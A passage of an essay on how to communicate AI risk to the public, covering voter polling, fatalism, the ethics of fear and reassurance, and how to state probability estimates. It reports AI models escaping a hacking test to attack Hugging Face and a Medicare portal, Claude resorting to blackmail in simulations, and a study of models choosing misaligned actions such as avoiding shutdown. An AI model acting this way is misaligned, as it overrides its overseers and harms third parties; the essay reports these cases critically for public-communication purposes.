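| Senior congressional staff, April | The three issues they thought would matter most to voters | 6% (AI or data centres) |

The October figures come from EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), which puts the economy at 85%, the cost of living at 84% and health care at 69%. The staff survey is Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that on election day about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy.

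Voters who think AI is likely to end humanity seem little more likely than others to rank it among their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. Since 27% thought extinction likely, only about 2% of all voters thought so and also ranked AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures very rough, but a large gap would have shown up.

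According to Jain's headline, these voters "don't care". Some may not, or they may have given a pollster an answer they had hardly thought about. Others may care but see no way to vote on the issue. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and in a July survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 51% agreed with neither party's AI policies. A voter who thinks both candidates would do the same about AI has a good reason to choose between them on another issue, such as rents.

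Data centres are an exception. In *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, Jones (2026) found that seven in ten Americans opposed having one built in their area, 48% strongly. EconoTimes reports that in October, 30% of registered voters told Gallup that data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress. Electricity bills and noise explain some of this. But a data centre also has a specific location, a planning board that can refuse it and a hearing that residents can attend. Almost nothing else about AI gives people such an obvious place to object.

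### Fear, resignation and fatalism

Two people interviewed in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) show why it helps to keep these states apart. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, fears a particular loss. He can picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate all day and night. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained that the government was letting AI companies "do whatever they want". She sounds angry, but she is describing a policy that the government can reverse.

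Stewart might become resigned if nothing changed. A resigned person still wants a different outcome, and may even think it possible, but has stopped trying to get it, while a fatalist thinks the outcome is already settled. Evidence of a recent success might therefore persuade a resigned reader to try again, but a fatalist will need a reason to think the outcome can still change.

The closest thing to a standard measure of powerlessness is a pair of questions from the Pew Research Center. In its 2025 report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, based on an August 2024 survey, nearly six in ten adults said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and more than half wanted more control. Joseph Turow and colleagues had used a similar pair of questions about personal data in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015). They classed 58% of Americans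 as resigned, meaning that they wanted control but had come to accept that they had little.

Pew asked about people's own exposure to AI, for example when a bank uses it to screen loan applications. Someone can feel helpless about the bank and still think Congress can regulate OpenAI. So the Pew result doesn't show how many people think AI's overall course is beyond human influence. Polls about concern don't show this either, because an activist and someone who has given up can both say they are very concerned.

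No data yet show that alarm about AI causes fatalism. Even the weaker claim that the two often occur together is mostly guesswork. Jain's 25% seem fatalistic, but nobody asked them whether they thought anything could be done. Mayer and Smith's surveys on climate fatalism did not test the effect of frightening messages.

Some evidence, however, suggests that the public has not given up. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% of respondents wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. People who had given up would have less reason to ask for any of this. But some fatalists surely tell pollsters they want rules that they don't expect to get.

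Polls may also count some fatalists as unconcerned. People who see no way to reduce a danger may play it down, a response Witte called fear control. Anyone responding to AI this way would be among the 25% who told Quinnipiac that they were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

### Who calls AI inevitable

Both optimists and pessimists about AI describe its arrival as settled. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an optimistic essay from June 2025, Sam Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in a post about dying with dignity that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem". He published it on April Fools' Day 2022, which made some readers wonder how literally to take it, but the argument was long and bleak.

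A milder version is that if one company or country stops, a rival will carry on, so stopping achieves nothing. Ortutay and Sanders report that Donald Trump has resisted a slowdown because China might gain an advantage.

The argument that very powerful AI is inevitable can mean that somebody will build it eventually, that somebody will build it soon, or that no rule can affect how they build it. The evidence for the first claim is much better than the evidence for the last. A writer can accept that the technology is coming and still deny that it must come without outside testing.

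Whether a race can be stopped also depends on what the racers want. Suppose two companies would each rather slow down, provided the other does too. If each hears that the other never will, both keep racing and the prediction comes true. Talk of inevitability then helps keep the race going, and a credible promise from one side could help stop it. But if each company would rather race whatever the other does, promises won't slow them, and only an outside authority that can check and punish them will.

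The calls for a slowdown from Altman, Amodei and Musk in September fit the first case, though calling for one is easier than carrying it out. Governments have managed something similar under worse conditions. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. They kept testing underground, so the treaty addressed the fallout but did not end the arms race. Still, it shows that bitter rivals can give up part of what they are racing to do.

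Claims of inevitability, from either side of the AI debate, plausibly weaken readers' sense that they can act. No randomized experiment seems to have shown this effect for AI. Writers can avoid the risk without losing accuracy by stating what the outcome depends on. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is very alarming, but the word "if" leaves open whether anyone will build it.

### What makes an offered action credible

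"We must demand safe AI" doesn't tell readers anything they could do this week. A request is easier to believe in when it names the person who can grant it and says what that person should do. The message also needs to give some evidence that such requests have worked and say honestly what the reader's own action would add.

Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that in September Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called for "mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime". This gives a message a decision-maker to name and most of a request. Van Hollen already supports these measures, so the message is more useful to readers in other states, who can ask their own senators to support them. Including a bill number would improve the message, because a legislator can endorse "safeguards" in general but vote against every bill that would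 require them.

The hardest part of a message to write is the explanation of what one reader can contribute, because a single letter almost never decides a vote and readers know it. But a letter can be useful without deciding a vote. If, as the Punchbowl survey found, 94% of senior staff did not expect AI to be among voters' top three issues, an office that receives a letter about AI learns something it does not already assume.

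### What voters already prefer

Campaigners may not need to devote most of a leaflet to arguing that AI needs rules, as they often do. In June 2026, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters, who chose between pairs of policies for the most advanced systems.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
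| Required safeguards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The ban was temporary, lasting until research proved such systems safe. Only 16% of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

These numbers may be somewhat too high. The Institute used online panels that anyone can join, a method Roser excluded from the comparison of polls because it can give very biased results. The wording also favored the safeguards option, which mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, while the no-regulation option put responsibility for illegal activity on users. The 86% who agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch were responding to a single statement with no alternative, and few people will object to an off switch.

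The general result holds despite these objections, since Quinnipiac used random samples and found that 86% of respondents favoured independent safety standards, even if they slowed development. Support in the Institute's own survey ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking the question.

Democrats and Republicans also agree more on remedies than on how much they fear AI. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45%. In the Institute's poll, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory safeguards to no regulation. Participants in the Engagious focus groups likewise supported the policies whether or not they feared catastrophe.

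A message could tell readers that most people agree with them. A 2022 study by Gregg Sparkman and colleagues found that Americans greatly underestimated how many others supported climate policy. If the same is true of AI, the correct figure might strengthen readers' belief that a campaign could win, but nobody has shown that it would get them to write a letter.

In the same poll, voters preferred the ban on development when the alternative was no rules at all, but only 21% did when required safeguards were available. Support for keeping out local data centres likewise fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included guardrails. Offering a moderate remedy may therefore draw supporters away from a stronger one. That would help a campaign for safety tests, but campaigners for a ban have to explain why tests would not be enough.

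### Laws people can point to

State laws are the best available evidence that AI legislation can pass. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety measures for the largest models. Exactly a year later he signed a narrower one, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employee whistleblowers. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which has similar aims. California has also passed AB 316, its law against blaming an autonomous AI for harm.

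A fight in Washington makes an even better story for a campaign because the request was simple. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republican governors, attorneys general from both parties and many campaign groups objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

These cases show that legislators can act, and that a defeat need not be final. They are much weaker evidence that letters from ordinary people changed the outcome, since state officials had their own reasons to defend their powers. The Senate win was also temporary, because proposals to override state laws soon returned.

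The laws also don't show that AI has become safer. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's models got into the Medicare portal and attacked Hugging Face. Those incidents don't prove that the law failed, because it mostly requires companies to disclose what they do. But a leaflet that called it "the law that brought AI under control" would be false. It would be accurate, and still encouraging, to say that California passed SB 53 after an earlier bill had failed.

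### When the danger sounds solved

A message that overstates a remedy may also lead readers to conclude that somebody is already dealing with the problem. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding tested this with climate news in *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016). An optimistic text about progress in reducing emissions lowered people's sense of risk and their distress, which in turn weakened their motivation to act. The result fits the review by Peters and colleagues, in which efficacy mattered only when threat was high.

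Hornsey and Fielding's text described progress that was already happening, while the collective-efficacy exercise in the large American climate trial described what people had won by acting together. A message like "Emissions are falling" gives readers nothing to do, whereas "Campaigners got this law passed, and the next one needs votes" gives them a way to help. This difference probably explains why the results differed, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of message in otherwise identical texts.

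True statements about AI can make readers complacent if they suggest a problem is solved. A reader who learns only that OpenAI has blocked live internet access during training and evaluation may think the escapes are over. A fuller account would add that the company made this change itself, after the incidents, and that outsiders should be able to check whether it works. Complacency about regulation does not currently look widespread in the United States, given the 65% who think the government has done too little, but it could spread quickly after a well-publicised law that has gaps.

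### Experiments on news about solutions

Some journalists try to address a similar problem with solutions journalism, which reports on how people are responding to a problem and how well the response works. In *Solutions Journalism* (2019), the communication researcher Karen McIntyre randomly assigned people to read a news story that mentioned an effective solution to a social problem, an ineffective one or none. Readers of the effective version felt less negative and thought better of both the article and the solution, but they were no more likely to act or to intend to act.

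Baden, McIntyre and Homberg got a more encouraging result in *The Impact of Constructive News on Affective and Behavioural Responses* (2019). People who read solution-focused stories felt better and reported stronger intentions to do something positive than people who read catastrophic ones. Part of the difference may come from the catastrophic stories lowering motivation rather than the solution-focused ones raising it. The study also measured intentions rather than actions.

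These studies fit Roniger's findings about the hopeful article on AI. They give little reason to expect that adding a paragraph about remedies will by itself lead readers to write to Congress. News stories usually only describe what other people did, because reporters avoid telling readers how to lobby. A campaign is free to ask readers to write.

### A doom-only paragraph, rewritten

The following paragraph is invented, but it resembles many real ones:

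> AI companies are building machines that will soon be smarter than all of us. The machines are already breaking out. Nobody knows how to control them, the companies will never stop racing, and politicians aren't paying attention. By the time most people notice, it will be too late.

Only one of its claims is close to established, that nobody knows how to control systems smarter than people, and it leaves the reader with no reason to do anything. A version for American readers could keep the danger and go on to a request:

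> AI companies are racing to build systems smarter than people, and nobody has shown how to keep such systems under control. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when they broke out of the test and attacked a real company. The damage was limited, but a far more capable system might be impossible to stop, and some leading researchers fear that it could kill us all. Congress could require independent safety checks on the most powerful models, including those that companies are still testing in-house. You can write to both your senators and ask whether they would vote for that, yes or no. The Senate has supported AI rules before, voting 99 to 1 in 2025 to let states keep making their own. Safety checks won't catch everything, and one letter won't pass a law. But this spring, hardly any senior staff in Congress expected AI to be among voters' top issues, and by writing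 you can tell them that it is one of yours.

The rewrite is about as frightening as the original, and probably more so for a reader who had never heard of the July incident. Its forecasts use "might" and "could" instead of "will", and it describes both the companies and the models as actors.

The words "still testing in-house" matter because the models in the July incident attacked Hugging Face during a test. Compulsory safety tests before release are the obvious thing to ask for, since 71% supported them in the Institute's poll, but a law that applied only at release would have come too late. A remedy has to fit the danger just described, or attentive readers will notice and trust the rest less.

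The second version is more than three times as long as the first. If space is short, the writer can cut the Senate vote before the request, because a reader who is persuaded but has nothing to ask for is no better off than after the first paragraph. Once a suitable bill exists, its number should replace the general description. Readers in other countries will need a different legislature and a different example of success, and in most of those countries they will be less worried to begin with.

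## The ethics of frightening or reassuring the public

In an interview published in *Discover* magazine in October 1989, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described a "double ethical bind". As a scientist he had to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts", but as a human being he also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change. He said this required public support and therefore press coverage, so scientists had to "offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements" and say little about their doubts. Schneider thought no formula could solve the problem. Each scientist had to balance being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant being both.

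Critics kept quoting Schneider on scary scenarios and usually left out the hope he had expressed. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon attributed to him a sentence he had never said, that scientists should consider "stretching the truth". Schneider replied in print that he had been complaining about soundbites, which leave no time for either the caveats or the full range of dangers. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. Yoshua Bengio's comparison of AI to a baby tiger is a fair example, since nobody knows what the cub will grow into. Schneider also advised writing at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them. But most people read only the shortest version, so it has to be honest by itself.

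### What a communicator owes the audience

The US National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989) separates informing people from influencing them, and describes a scale of techniques from pure information to deception. Highlighting some facts over others, which no writer can avoid, is close to the information end. Appeals to emotion depend less on facts, so they need more justification.

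The Council holds that deception is never appropriate, and that a true statement can deceive if it omits "a vital qualification." By that standard, the version of the Medicare story that left out OpenAI could deceive readers even though every sentence in it was true. Writers can catch many such omissions by asking who set the goal and who chose the means.

The Council holds government officials to a stricter standard than campaigners, because officials hold a public trust and audiences expect campaigners to take sides. But it warns both groups against persuading people while pretending only to inform them. Such persuasion works best when it goes unnoticed, and it can destroy trust if discovered.

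In *Risk Analysis* in 1990, Granger Morgan and Lester Lave opened a discussion of the ethics of practising and studying risk communication. The ethics of studying it matter for AI because a proper test of messages of doom would give thousands of people a text that might leave them hopeless. The researchers would owe those participants a fuller account afterwards, including what they could do about the danger.

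*Communicating Uncertainty*, by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, bases the duty to be candid on what people need to make decisions. Expert knowledge has little practical value to people who don't know how sound it is. Fischhoff also thinks that too much hesitation can do harm, because people may overlook a hesitant claim in favor of overstated ones. The philosopher Hugh Desmond describes a related dilemma from the Covid pandemic, in which an expert who plays down uncertainty may get people to act sooner but may also turn out to be wrong.

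Cautious reporting can also mislead the public. *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty* (Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer, 2014) examines how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported future sea levels in 2007. The panel's main projections, a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, left out possible rapid changes in the flow of the ice sheets because scientists could not estimate them well. A reader who saw only the range could easily have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case. The paper proposes five principles for such situations: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process and a statement of how uncertain the conclusions are. The sea-level range was precise, but it omitted a risk that a town would need to know about when deciding how high to build a sea wall.

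### When a frightening message manipulates

A film of a patient dying of emphysema adds no facts to the statement that smoking causes emphysema, but as the National Research Council notes, it affects people differently. Whether the film is manipulative depends on how manipulation is defined. According to the philosopher Robert Noggle, a manipulator tries to lead someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator thinks they should be. Emotions can be mistaken in roughly the way beliefs can, as when someone is terrified of a harmless spider or calm on a burning ship. A smoker frightened by the film may be feeling fear that the facts already warranted.

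One test for a frightening message is whether the fear fits the evidence and whether people are still able to reason about what to do. An account of the July attack on Hugging Face that mentions the limited damage can meet both conditions. The same account under a picture of a red-eyed robot fails the first, because the picture makes readers fear something that wasn't there. "Sign in the next ten minutes or your children will die" fails the second even if the danger is real, because it gives readers no time to check the claim.

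In 2004, Gerard Hastings, Martine Stead and John Webb raised objections to fear appeals that this test doesn't fully answer. They pointed out that most of the evidence came from laboratory experiments, in which people can't look away, many participants are students, and researchers measure the effects soon afterwards. Fear tends to work less well in real campaigns and has more side effects. It can make the people most at risk chronically anxious and leave others complacent. It may also widen inequality, because better-off people are more likely to respond to the advice.

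All three side effects are plausible for AI. Someone who already loses sleep over AI may read every new warning, while the person the campaign wanted to reach ignores them. A retired lawyer can act on fear by writing to a senator, but someone working two jobs may just be left afraid. A message that passes the test for one reader on one day can still do harm when it follows many others like it.

Hastings and colleagues were writing about social marketing, which is mostly used to persuade people to change their own habits. A warning about AI also concerns a public decision, and people have a claim to know what is at stake even if it upsets them. Withholding that information to spare their feelings would mean making the decision for them. The objections therefore apply more to unnecessary fear than to frightening facts. If a milder draft would inform and persuade people equally well, the writer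 should use it. In the health research, highly frightening messages had no detectable advantage over moderately frightening ones, so the most alarming draft will rarely be necessary.

### Applying the test to reassurance

In 1976, as Californians prepared to vote on the future of nuclear power, the San Francisco office of a federal energy agency distributed 78,000 pamphlets defending the industry's safety. According to the National Research Council, the General Accounting Office issued a critical report, Congress was outraged, and the agency lost credibility, then lost more by responding evasively. The agency got into trouble for trying to reassure people about an issue they were about to vote on.

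"AI is only a tool" is fair reassurance about a program that sorts invoices. As a general statement in 2026, it fails the first condition because the calm it encourages doesn't fit the evidence about agents that choose unauthorised means. It may also fail the second, since someone who thinks there is no danger has little reason to look into it. The FrameWorks Institute's definition of AI as pattern-finding can have this effect without any intention to mislead, but someone who repeats such a definition after reading about the summer's incidents has less excuse.

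Some reassurance is accurate and useful. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. A frightened teenager should hear that, but with the word "today's" and the date included, because the finding could become outdated. Communicators can also honestly calm people about how to respond without denying the danger. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) covers security experts who argue that the incidents on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic.

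### If the communicator expects catastrophe

Some people who warn about AI think catastrophe is more likely than not. If they tell the public only that AI "carries risks", they leave out vital information about how likely they think catastrophe is. Similarly, a doctor who expects a patient to die within a year may choose words carefully, but shouldn't describe the illness as something to keep an eye on.

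The philosopher Catriona McKinnon's "Climate Change: Against Despair" (2014) gives a reason to hesitate before passing on despair. It treats despair as the loss of hope and examines people who have given up because they think cutting their own emissions makes no difference. McKinnon argues that the judgments behind this despair are unsound. Hope requires only that a good outcome be possible, so evidence that it is unlikely doesn't make hope irrational. Hope also helps people act, whereas someone who despairs stops trying and may help bring about the failure they expected.

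Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will kill everyone, and that an international treaty would reduce it to 80%. The treaty would double the chance of survival, from 10% to 20%. There is still a great deal worth doing, however pessimistic the researcher is. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, in his bleak post about dying with dignity, urged readers to keep improving humanity's odds.

McKinnon's case is easier to make for climate change than for extinction. Any reduction in warming prevents some harm, even if it falls short of the goal. If AI kills everyone, an effort that fell just short may have achieved nothing. A researcher's efforts can still change the probability of extinction beforehand, but that is less consoling than a partial reduction in warming. A hopeful forecast also isn't true just because hope is useful. A researcher who believes the chance of extinction is 90%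 can't honestly tell the public it is 30% to keep up morale.

The best solution is to separate the forecast about machines from the forecast about people. "Nobody knows how to control a system much smarter than us" is a claim about the state of research. "Governments will never act in time" is a claim about what the audience and its representatives will choose, and hearing it may affect their choice. A pessimist can make both claims but should present them differently:

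"I think we will probably lose control of AI if companies keep going as they are. I doubt governments will stop them in time, but they could, and I would start with a treaty that includes inspections."

This is honest about the speaker's expectations and doesn't present a political guess as a law of nature.

### Leading with children while fearing extinction

A campaigner who fears human extinction from AI can start by talking about chatbots that harm teenagers without saying anything false. Whether this is fair depends on what supporters would say if they learned the main reason for the campaign.

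A parent who signs a petition and later finds out might complain that the campaign used children as bait. The campaigner can answer that if the law really would protect children, and the campaign would not drop that part in a deal. The parent might also complain of having supported rules whose main purpose nobody had mentioned. Only disclosure answers that. It needn't take up much space:

"This bill would make companies test chatbots for harm to children. Many of us also fear that more powerful AI could escape human control, and the bill would require tests for that too."

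A thirty-second advertisement can leave out the second sentence if the campaign's website and its briefings for legislators include it prominently. If people would withdraw their support on learning what a law is for, that is a reason to tell them, though some campaigners will object that mentioning extinction would drive supporters away. Secrecy is also risky because critics already suspect AI companies of having hidden commercial motives for their warnings.

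A parents' group that cares only about chatbots has nothing extra to disclose, even if its allies fear extinction.

### How to state a personal estimate

On 8 September 2026, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote on X that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade." CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) confirmed that he had made this estimate, and other outlets repeated it but left parts out.

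The CBS headline keeps "more than" but omits the decade. The headline of *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) gives the ten years but drops "more than". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) has no number in its headline, so it could refer to any chance above zero. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's post correctly, then describes it as a chance that AI will destroy humanity "by 2030". The mistake may come from Jacob Coxon's resignation post of the same day, which *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) quotes as giving "the end of the decade".

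Changing the period changes the claim substantially. If the annual risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4% chance over the first four, while a 10% chance within four years would mean about 23% over ten. Hubinger probably places even less of the danger in the early years, since, according to Maxwell, he considers current risks low and his estimate concerns a future without proper safeguards.

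Shendruk objects mainly that the figure has no data behind it but sounds scientific, which gives it undeserved authority. Geoffrey Hinton partly agrees. He puts the risk at 10% to 20%, but Scribner quotes him as saying that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

Leaving numbers out can keep people from seeing that they disagree about a risk, because they may read the same words as different probabilities. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Readers could take "meaningful risk" to mean 2% or 40%. In 1951 the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant when they jointly approved the phrase "serious possibility" in a report on a Soviet attack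 on Yugoslavia. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Schneider advised keeping the number and saying whether it is objective or subjective. An insurer's estimate of house fires is objective in that it rests on a long record of fires, while Hubinger's is subjective because nobody has a record of civilisations that built advanced AI. The table compares Hubinger's estimate with others that Scribner reports.

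| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI killing all humans within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | "Doom", which can mean extinction, collapse or loss of control |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom" |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom" |

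Averaging these figures could mislead, because they may describe different events over different periods. Scribner also presents an expert survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, which put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. That is about twice Hubinger's minimum, over a period half as long, but the harm could fall far short of extinction.

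A fair short version would be:

"Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within ten years. This is his judgment, and nobody can calculate the odds. He considers the risk from current AI low. Other experts' estimates range from far lower than his to near certainty."

If only one sentence will fit, the person, the period and the word "personally" should stay.

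### Saying what would show a warning wrong

People who hear the same alarm for years may reasonably stop listening. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post from mid-2025, asks people worried about AI to commit to questioning their focus on doom in 2028 if the situation still feels basically the same as when the post appeared. It suggests that talk about AI doom may be going round in a loop while seeming ever more urgent, and that some of the fear may come from private pain rather than evidence. The post concedes that this explanation, if wrong, might be hard to disprove conclusively. Even if it were true of some people, it would not show that their arguments were wrong.

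Commenters on the post objected mainly to the date. One wrote that most people they knew with fairly short forecasts expected the decisive period around 2032 to 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would not contradict them. Others replied that the public mostly hears the shortest forecasts, because those spread best. If 2028 passes uneventfully, many people will conclude that the experts raised a false alarm, even though most experts never named that year.

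Someone in the discussion asked whether the timeline in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, was sincere or chosen to scare people. A commenter, apparently one of its writers, replied that it had been sincere, but that a year later they put the chance at 50% by the end of 2028. Admitting this in public is good practice, and it would be better still to do so on the page where most people read the original forecast.

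A probability like Hubinger's is hard to prove wrong. Suppose a reader is undecided between his estimate, taken as 10%, and an estimate of one in a thousand. If everyone is alive in 2036, that outcome had a 90% chance under the first estimate and a 99.9% chance under the second. By Bayes' rule, the reader's confidence in the first should fall only from 50% to about 47%. Survival is therefore weak evidence against a 10% warning, though it would be strong evidence against a claim of near certainty.

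Communicators therefore need to name earlier signs that would change their minds. Someone who warns that AI systems will escape their developers' control could say, "If independent inspectors get full access to the major companies and find no unauthorised behaviour for three years, while the systems become much more capable, I will say publicly that I was too worried." The inspectors matter because a company could report fewer incidents by detecting fewer. People who reassure the public have the same duty to say in advance which kinds of incident would change their minds.

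A warning can also fail to come true because people heeded it. Stating its condition at the start ("if companies keep testing models without outside checks") makes it easier to tell a warning that was heeded from one that was wrong. Events so far have not supported a more relaxed view. After the attack on Hugging Face, it is hard to argue that the situation still feels as it did in mid-2025. That supports concern about controlling AI, but it doesn't show that extinction is near.

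### Distress and violence

*Consider chilling out in 2028* compares the danger to a house sinking into quicksand over decades. Alarm suits a house fire, but nobody can stay alarmed for twenty years, and people who try end up exhausted and still in danger. The post describes people who see no point in saving for retirement and wonder whether it is ethical to have children. One commenter took about a decade to get over despair about this and other moral worries, and reports being happier and more useful since. In the discussion of another LessWrong post, *AI practical advice for the worried*, an anonymous reader mentioned suicidal thoughts in connection with fears about AI.

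These few accounts come from a forum whose users worry about AI more than most people do. They can't show how common such distress is or what caused it, but they are enough to justify some precautions. A message likely to reach very frightened people should tell them where to find help, and advise anyone thinking about suicide to contact a crisis line or emergency services. It can also say that ordinary plans still make sense. Even if Hubinger's estimate is right, someone could still be far more likely than not to need their pension.

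Valenti and Wilkins (1995), in *An ethical risk communication protocol for science and mass communication*, hold that risk communication should first do no harm and then promote public dialogue. The first rule is more workable if it covers only harm that the message could have avoided. Bad news nearly always upsets somebody, so a literal reading would forbid almost any true warning.

Violence is a rarer but more serious risk of frightening the public. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international ban. Some critics took this as a call for violence, although he was describing what states should do under an agreement, not what individuals should do. In April 2026, news organisations reported that someone had thrown a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors said the man they charged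 had been carrying a document about AI's danger to humanity. That links the attack to a belief, but doesn't show which warnings he had read or whether the attack would have happened without them.

A writer can foresee that "these people are murdering your children" might sound to somebody like permission for violence, though a true warning is not wrong just because one person uses it to excuse a crime. Some portrayals of AI as a tool carry more of this risk than portrayals of it as an agent, because they give readers a human target. Communicators can still hold companies responsible by criticising a decision, such as putting a model on the live internet without safeguards, instead of portraying their staff as killers. They should not say where anyone lives. An angry message should also plainly reject violence and suggest something lawful that readers can do.

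### Warnings as training data

Companies train language models on text from the internet, including what people write about AI, so warnings about hostile AI might teach models to behave that way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits the simulations in which Claude and other companies' models sometimes resorted to blackmail. Anthropic thinks stories about evil AI caused Claude's blackmail, according to *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026).

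Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report the best controlled test so far in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four small language models from scratch on nearly the same data and varied only the text about AI. For two models, they added millions of invented documents in which AI systems behaved badly or well, about 1% of the training data. They then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. Only some of the situations matched the invented documents.

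| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching situations | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the models. The added bad examples had a small effect, and only in situations like the ones they described. Removing most discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable text, so the missing warnings can't explain all of the improvement. The good examples had by far the largest effect.

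Developers also train models further before release. After that, the model that had read extra bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. But when Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm persisted. Their models were much less capable than the best current ones, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than working for hours as an agent.

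This is a poor reason to stop warning people. The added documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or word fragments, which is roughly four million thousand-word articles, so one more leaflet makes no measurable difference. Developers also choose what to train on and can filter out frightening text or add better examples, while the public can learn about the danger only by reading about it. A writer who wants to help anyway could sometimes describe an AI system that had the opportunity to misbehave and didn't, as many of the good examples in the experiment did. But the story has to be true or clearly labelled as fiction, since people will read it too.

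### A checklist before publishing

- Would a reader who later learned everything the writer knows feel misled by what the message left out?
- Does the level of fear or calm fit the evidence, and would a milder version work as well?
- Does the message give people time and a way to check its claims, and something lawful they can do?
- Does every probability come with a name, an outcome, a period and any conditions, and does the reader learn that others disagree?
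- Has the writer kept what AI may do separate from what people may choose to do about it?
- Can supporters easily find out the campaign's main concern, if it isn't the one in the headline?
- Has the writer said what would show the message wrong, and by when?
- What will the message do to someone who is already terrified, or already furious?
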